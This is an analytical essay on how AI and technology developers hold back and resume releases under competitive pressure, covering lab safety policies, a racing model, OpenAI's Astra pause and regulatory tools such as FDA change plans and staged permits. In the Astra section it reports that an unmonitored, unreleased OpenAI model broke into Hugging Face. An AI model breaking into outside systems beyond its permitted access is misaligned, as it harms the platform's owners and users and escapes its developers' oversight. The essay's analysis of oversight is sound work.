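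Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally." This division replaced the commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to keep the risk from its own models acceptable.

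The newer policy promises a delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

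Anthropic's promises don't cover the case in which a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the promises don't cover, but it has not committed to pausing.

#### Does each release excuse the next?

The main defense of these clauses is the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic adds that a lab that pauses alone may lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them.

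Critics object that developers use each release to justify another. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's clause drew this kind of criticism as soon as it appeared, and quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

Suppose the leading labs block 99% of dangerous requests and a newcomer blocks only 80%. OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the other lab would allow it to drop to 81%, so the share of dangerous requests that succeed would rise from 1% to 19%. A lab without that rule could drop to 80% or lower, and the next lab could then use that to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's rule is better because careful labs that all followed it could not lower one another's standards, but it still lets the least careful lab in the industry set the minimum.

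OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, might prevent such a fall, depending on the baseline. If the company measures each increase in risk from the level just before it, a series of small increases could pass even if their total would fail when measured from a fixed date. OpenAI's text does not give a date.

### A model of racing developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyzed the incentive behind such clauses in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They imagined *n* teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, and made these assumptions:

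- Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

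Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, the cut makes disaster more likely by *d*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

(*d*/*μ*) × *e* × *s* = *d*/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

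If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take full precautions and the risk would be zero. The same would happen if skill varied twice as much, because cutting corners would then be less likely to decide the race.

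More surprisingly, the researchers find that information can make the race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' skill, the leading team can set its safety level no higher than its lead divided by *e*, because otherwise the team behind could benefit from taking fewer precautions to overtake it. When the teams are almost equal in skill, the winner therefore takes almost no precautions. In the two-team example, the average lead is a third, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

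Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead follows the same logic, since a leader can use its extra time for safety work. The model also suggests why the company was unwilling to promise a delay in a close race.

But the model leaves out much of what happened in the cases above. It has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, whereas real labs release a series of systems and can withdraw a bad one. Its teams face no regulators, lawsuits or customers who value safety. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding after one crash and its failure to disclose the dragging, and those losses gave its rivals a commercial reason to be careful. Precautions also don't always slow a company down, since good monitoring may let it release a system it would otherwise have to withhold. The model concerns an AI that would transform the world, so it does little to explain why a company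 would put face recognition in a camera or glasses.

The teams in the race model also cannot make binding agreements, which would be the obvious way to stop the race. OpenAI has proposed that labs adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before going past each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary, gives the company's argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI also decided to publish one measure of its models' progress over time. In the model, publishing progress without a binding rule could make the teams skimp more on safety. A rule that every team had to follow would remove that option, but OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a lab would pass.

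### Evidence of pressure inside the labs

Anthropic told Business Insider that its 2026 safety policy change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

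Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that readers had thought so, and that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions.

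Karnofsky's point makes the change less of a breach, but it also means the old commitment was weaker than it looked. Anthropic still changed a standard in response to rivals, as the pressure explanation predicts. This doesn't show that it released any particular model too early. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also raises the worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

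In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, while GPT-4's testers had about six months. One tester told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports.

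Automation can explain part of the cut in testing time, because a computer can run thousands of prompts overnight. It is a less convincing reason to give skilled attackers less time, since they learn from each failure and may need weeks to find a way through. Outsiders would need to know whether the shorter tests found as many faults as longer ones would have to judge the reply.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team at the end of July 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts the work is divided by subject, and the dispute is over whether a team remains. The reorganization could make it harder for the company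 to see risks that span those subjects, but it is not evidence that anyone rushed a release.

#### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is evidence on the other side. The company's framework had already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

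*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, putting its largest training run on hold, and introducing monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs. A company that responded only to commercial pressure would have little reason to take on this expense over a model that had not yet caused any known harm.

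It had other reasons, though. A different unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because the company underestimated what it could do. Labs were under increased scrutiny after such incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and public pressure can make a company more cautious.

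On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would have at release. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the release three days later, about a month after the pause.

The weak point is that OpenAI was revising its standard while applying it, which makes it hard to tell whether Astra met the standard or helped to define it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when it announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, Astra was already close to that level or past it. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The changes OpenAI described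 were stricter than the old rules, so it does not appear to have lowered its threshold to allow a launch.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Safety work and demand tend to grow together because a company that expects a large market for a product will spend more on making it safe. If the company then releases the product, either safety gains or commercial pressure could explain the decision. Both explanations may also be true, since commercial pressure can determine when the company decides even if its decision depends on test results.

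Revenue can also pay for safety directly. Few companies could afford to spend a fifth more on computing to monitor their models, or to double their safeguards staff in a month, as Anthropic did before launching Fable. Safety gains are still real when a company pays for them with profits from earlier releases, and a commercial motive is not evidence that a product is dangerous.

A better question is whether the company would have made the same decision without the safety gains, or without the commercial pressure. Would Anthropic have launched Fable in June 2026 if its testers had found a universal jailbreak in May? Would it have waited until September if no rival had been close? Outsiders can't test this, and the people who made the decisions may not know either.

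Counting cases does not solve the problem, because developers don't announce every hold. Suppose they announce ten holds and later reverse eight of them, and keep another 40 private and reverse four of those. Someone who saw only the announced holds would think 80% end in a reversal, when the real figure is 24%.

The missing cases are probably not typical. Meta dropped face recognition from its first smart glasses in 2021 partly over ethical concerns, but the public learned why through news reports. A company that abandons a product after a bad test has little reason to announce the decision, so outsiders will miss many of the decisions in which safety evidence prevailed. They will also miss products that a company privately held back and then released under pressure, because they never knew about the hold.

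## What makes a reversal checkable by outsiders?

Outsiders can check a reversal if the developer wrote down the conditions for lifting the hold when it announced it, and if someone publishes the results. Few of the companies in the cases above did both. Regulators and legislators already use four procedures that would help: fixing conditions in advance, giving permission in steps, issuing permits that officials can withdraw, and making companies publish their safety rules and report incidents.

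### Conditions fixed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review any significant change to a medical device before the company can sell the new version. This is slow for AI software, which developers update often, so the FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should have three parts: the changes the company intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks and benefits of the changes. The 2025 edition keeps the same structure. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, provided they pass the tests.

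IMVARIA used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. The new version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Required | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
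| Patients with the disease whom it identified | More than 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | More than 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan also required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one on either measure, and the new version met that requirement. It identified three more patients out of 83 than the old version did, which could be chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement.

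The case also shows that a preset condition doesn't guarantee reliable software or an independent test. A pass mark of 30% would allow the software to miss nearly seven in ten patients with the disease. Company staff were among the researchers, who tested the update on the same 300 patients as the first version. If a company does that for many updates, its software may end up working better for those patients than for anyone else.

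If a change fails its tests, the FDA expects the company to record the failure and not make the change. The company may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if, say, a scanner was faulty, but outsiders need to know how often it happens. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, testing methods and required performance, but does not list failed tests.

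A plan also keeps the use fixed. In one FDA example, a company has software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. The company can extend it to new smartphones under its plan, but needs a new application to offer it directly to patients. A similar rule for police cameras would stop a supplier from using good results on mugshots to justify live alerts.

Change plans are still unusual. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorized in 2024.

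### Permission in numbered steps

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. The company described three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
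2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

Nolla can move up a stage only if it reaches 95% agreement with the physicians, causes no serious adverse events and gets written approval from the state. Unlike OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, this pilot has a stated result that would stop it.

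The agreement target is a reasonable test for its size. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% among the first 100 patients. The safety target is a weaker test. By the rule of three, seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients is compatible with a true event rate of up to 3%, and seeing none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. Nolla chose acne partly because treating it carries little risk, but the same results would be weak evidence that an AI could safely prescribe heart drugs.

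Agreement may also overstate how good the AI is, because a physician who sees its prescription first may be inclined to accept it. Nolla could check this by having some physicians write their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

The last stage depends on sampling. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are dangerous, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. In those cases, the pilot would depend on patients reporting side effects.

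The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds some outside control. It lasts 12 months, prevents Nolla from using its permission for any other service, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes. It also allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with outside auditors the state has vetted. The parties can change the safety protocol by written agreement, so outsiders can rely on the published stages only if the state also publishes any amendments.

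Utah had already tried a similar design with another company, Doctronic, for renewing existing prescriptions. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. His objection applies mainly to the later stages, when physicians no longer see every case, and only good results from the early stages could answer it.

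### Permits that officials can withdraw

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Mishra (2026) reports that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The text adopted by the California DMV requires those miles to cover the whole operational design domain, so a company that plans to operate on foggy hills must test there. The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations, according to Automotive Fleet.

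The mileage requirement is far too low to show that a car is safe. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have more than an 80% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Cars ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance. The requirement can expose a very bad system, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for finer judgments about safety.

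Separate permits for testing and deployment are more useful when something goes wrong, because the DMV can stop passenger service while letting a company go on testing with a driver. It can revoke a permit if it finds an "imminent hazard" or an unreasonable risk, though the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk", according to Inside Global Tech. After Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023, it needed the DMV's agreement to run driverless cars again, even if its own managers thought they had fixed the problem.

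### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers of advanced general-purpose AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main duties in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits under the Illinois law.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
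|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws requires an official to test a model or approve its release. California's comes closest to a review of the decision, because a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new model. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That makes it harder for a company to lower its standard quietly before a launch, but the law does not set a minimum standard.

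An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company followed its own framework when it released a model, including whether it changed a target after seeing the results. But an annual audit may come months after the release, and a company can easily comply with a vague framework. If the framework lets managers weigh a rival's safeguards "with other factors," an auditor can confirm that they did so but can't conclude that they reached the wrong answer.

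Officials can learn about failures after release from incident reports, but these, like Waymo's recalls, may not show how often the system fails. The laws also mainly cover catastrophic risks from general-purpose models, so they would not have applied to most of the decisions about face recognition or driverless cars.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Without a law, outsiders have to rely on companies to report on themselves. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83.3%.

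The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft. An earlier version of the study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gives an average score of 17% for that commitment and 52% overall.

The study shows that, for much of what the companies promised, the public has no way to tell whether they did it. The scores depend on what companies publish, so they don't mean that companies broke about half of their promises. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would get a low score. A company could also score well by publishing a great deal about weak measures. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but an outside auditor could check those measures and publish only the conclusion.

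### A specimen record

A developer could make most reversals checkable by publishing a one-page record when the hold begins. The following example is for an imaginary robotaxi company whose cars have driven into closed freeway lanes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Driverless passenger rides on freeways in one state |
| Reason for the hold | Cars have entered lanes and ramps closed for roadworks |
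| Measure | The share of closures that cars enter, out of all the closures they meet |
| Level required | No more than one in 1,000, shown with 95% confidence, with no increase in needless stops in open lanes |
| Who tests | A laboratory chosen by the regulator, using closures the company has not seen, which publishes every result |
| Return to the hold | Four entries in any batch of 1,000 closures, or one entry that injures someone |
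| Changes to this record | The company publishes the old wording, the new wording and its reason before rides resume |

As in the earlier Waymo example, the test would take about 3,000 closures if the cars entered none. Returning to the hold takes four entries in a batch, rather than one, because even cars that meet the standard will sometimes enter a closure. At a true rate of one entry per 1,000 closures, about 2% of batches would set off the trigger. At one per 100, about 99% would.

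With such a record, an outsider could see whether the company resumed rides because its cars had improved or because it had changed the standard. In a record of Amazon's open-ended pause on police face comparison, the entries for the measure, the required level and the tester would be blank.

Some holds are based on reasons that no laboratory can test. If a company withholds live face recognition because the public has not agreed to it, the company could state in writing that it will lift the hold only if the city council votes for it after a public hearing.

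### Objections

A company can game a fixed measure. The robotaxi company could tune its software to recognize orange cones without getting better at closures marked with a parked truck, or program its cars to stop whenever they see anything orange. Hidden test cases make the first harder, and a limit on needless stops guards against the second. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the company similarly has to reduce false alarms while still detecting nearly as many real emergencies as before.

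Passing a test honestly may not show that a product does any good. A medical device, for example, can read scans accurately without helping anyone live longer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests that effects on patients are rarely tested, although its count relies on public registries and may miss companies' private studies. When a use is meant to benefit people, the record should therefore include at least one measure of that benefit, even if it takes longer to collect.

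Fixed measures can also miss a new danger. A record about closed lanes would not show that a car ignores a police officer's hand signals. The company should therefore treat meeting the listed level as necessary but not sufficient for release, and the regulator should be able to stop the service for a reason nobody foresaw. California's undefined term "unreasonable risk" helps with this, though a vague power is easier to misuse. An official who relies on it should publish the reason and say what would satisfy them. The US government gave neither a public reason nor the conditions that would satisfy it when it issued its June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5.

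The hardest objection is that delay could lead to preventable deaths. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that patients' failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Not all of those patients lack a renewal, so the figure does not show how many lives an AI could save. But if it could save even a small fraction of them, people would die during a year spent designing a perfect test.

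Staged permission reduces the harm from delay, since Nolla's first 100 patients get treatment while physicians check the AI. A change plan can even speed up safe improvements, because the company does not have to apply again for each one. Writing the record takes little time. Most of the delay comes from testing, which a developer can shorten by accepting less certainty where mistakes are mild and easy to reverse, as they usually are with acne treatment. The developer should also set a date for reviewing the hold, so that a useful product does not stay off the market because nobody has looked at it again.
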